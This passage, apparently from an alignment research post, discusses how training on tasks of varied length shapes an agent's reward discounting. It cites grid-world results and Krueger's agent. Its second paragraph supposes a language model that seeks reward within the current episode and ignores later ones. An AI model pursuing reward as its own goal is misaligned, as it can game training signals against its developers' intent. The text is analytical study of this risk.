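Training on varied tasks gives less reason to expect a single exponential discount curve. Samiei and colleagues found that the best effective horizon differed between three simple grid worlds, and tasks for language models differ far more in length. With γ = 0.9, a reward 1,000 steps away has almost no weight, but a higher γ can make short tasks harder to learn. An agent that works out when each task ends and weights all rewards equally until then could do well on all of them, if it learned to predict rewards over long tasks. Its preferences would be consistent within each task without being exponential, and it would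 give no weight to rewards after the task ended.

If varied training did favour reward-seeking, the result would be similar. A model that seeks reward in the current episode has reason to resist distractions until the episode ends, however long it is. If it gives no weight to reward in later episodes, it will still behave like Krueger's agent at the episode boundary, taking a reward of 1 today instead of leaving a reward of 10 for tomorrow.
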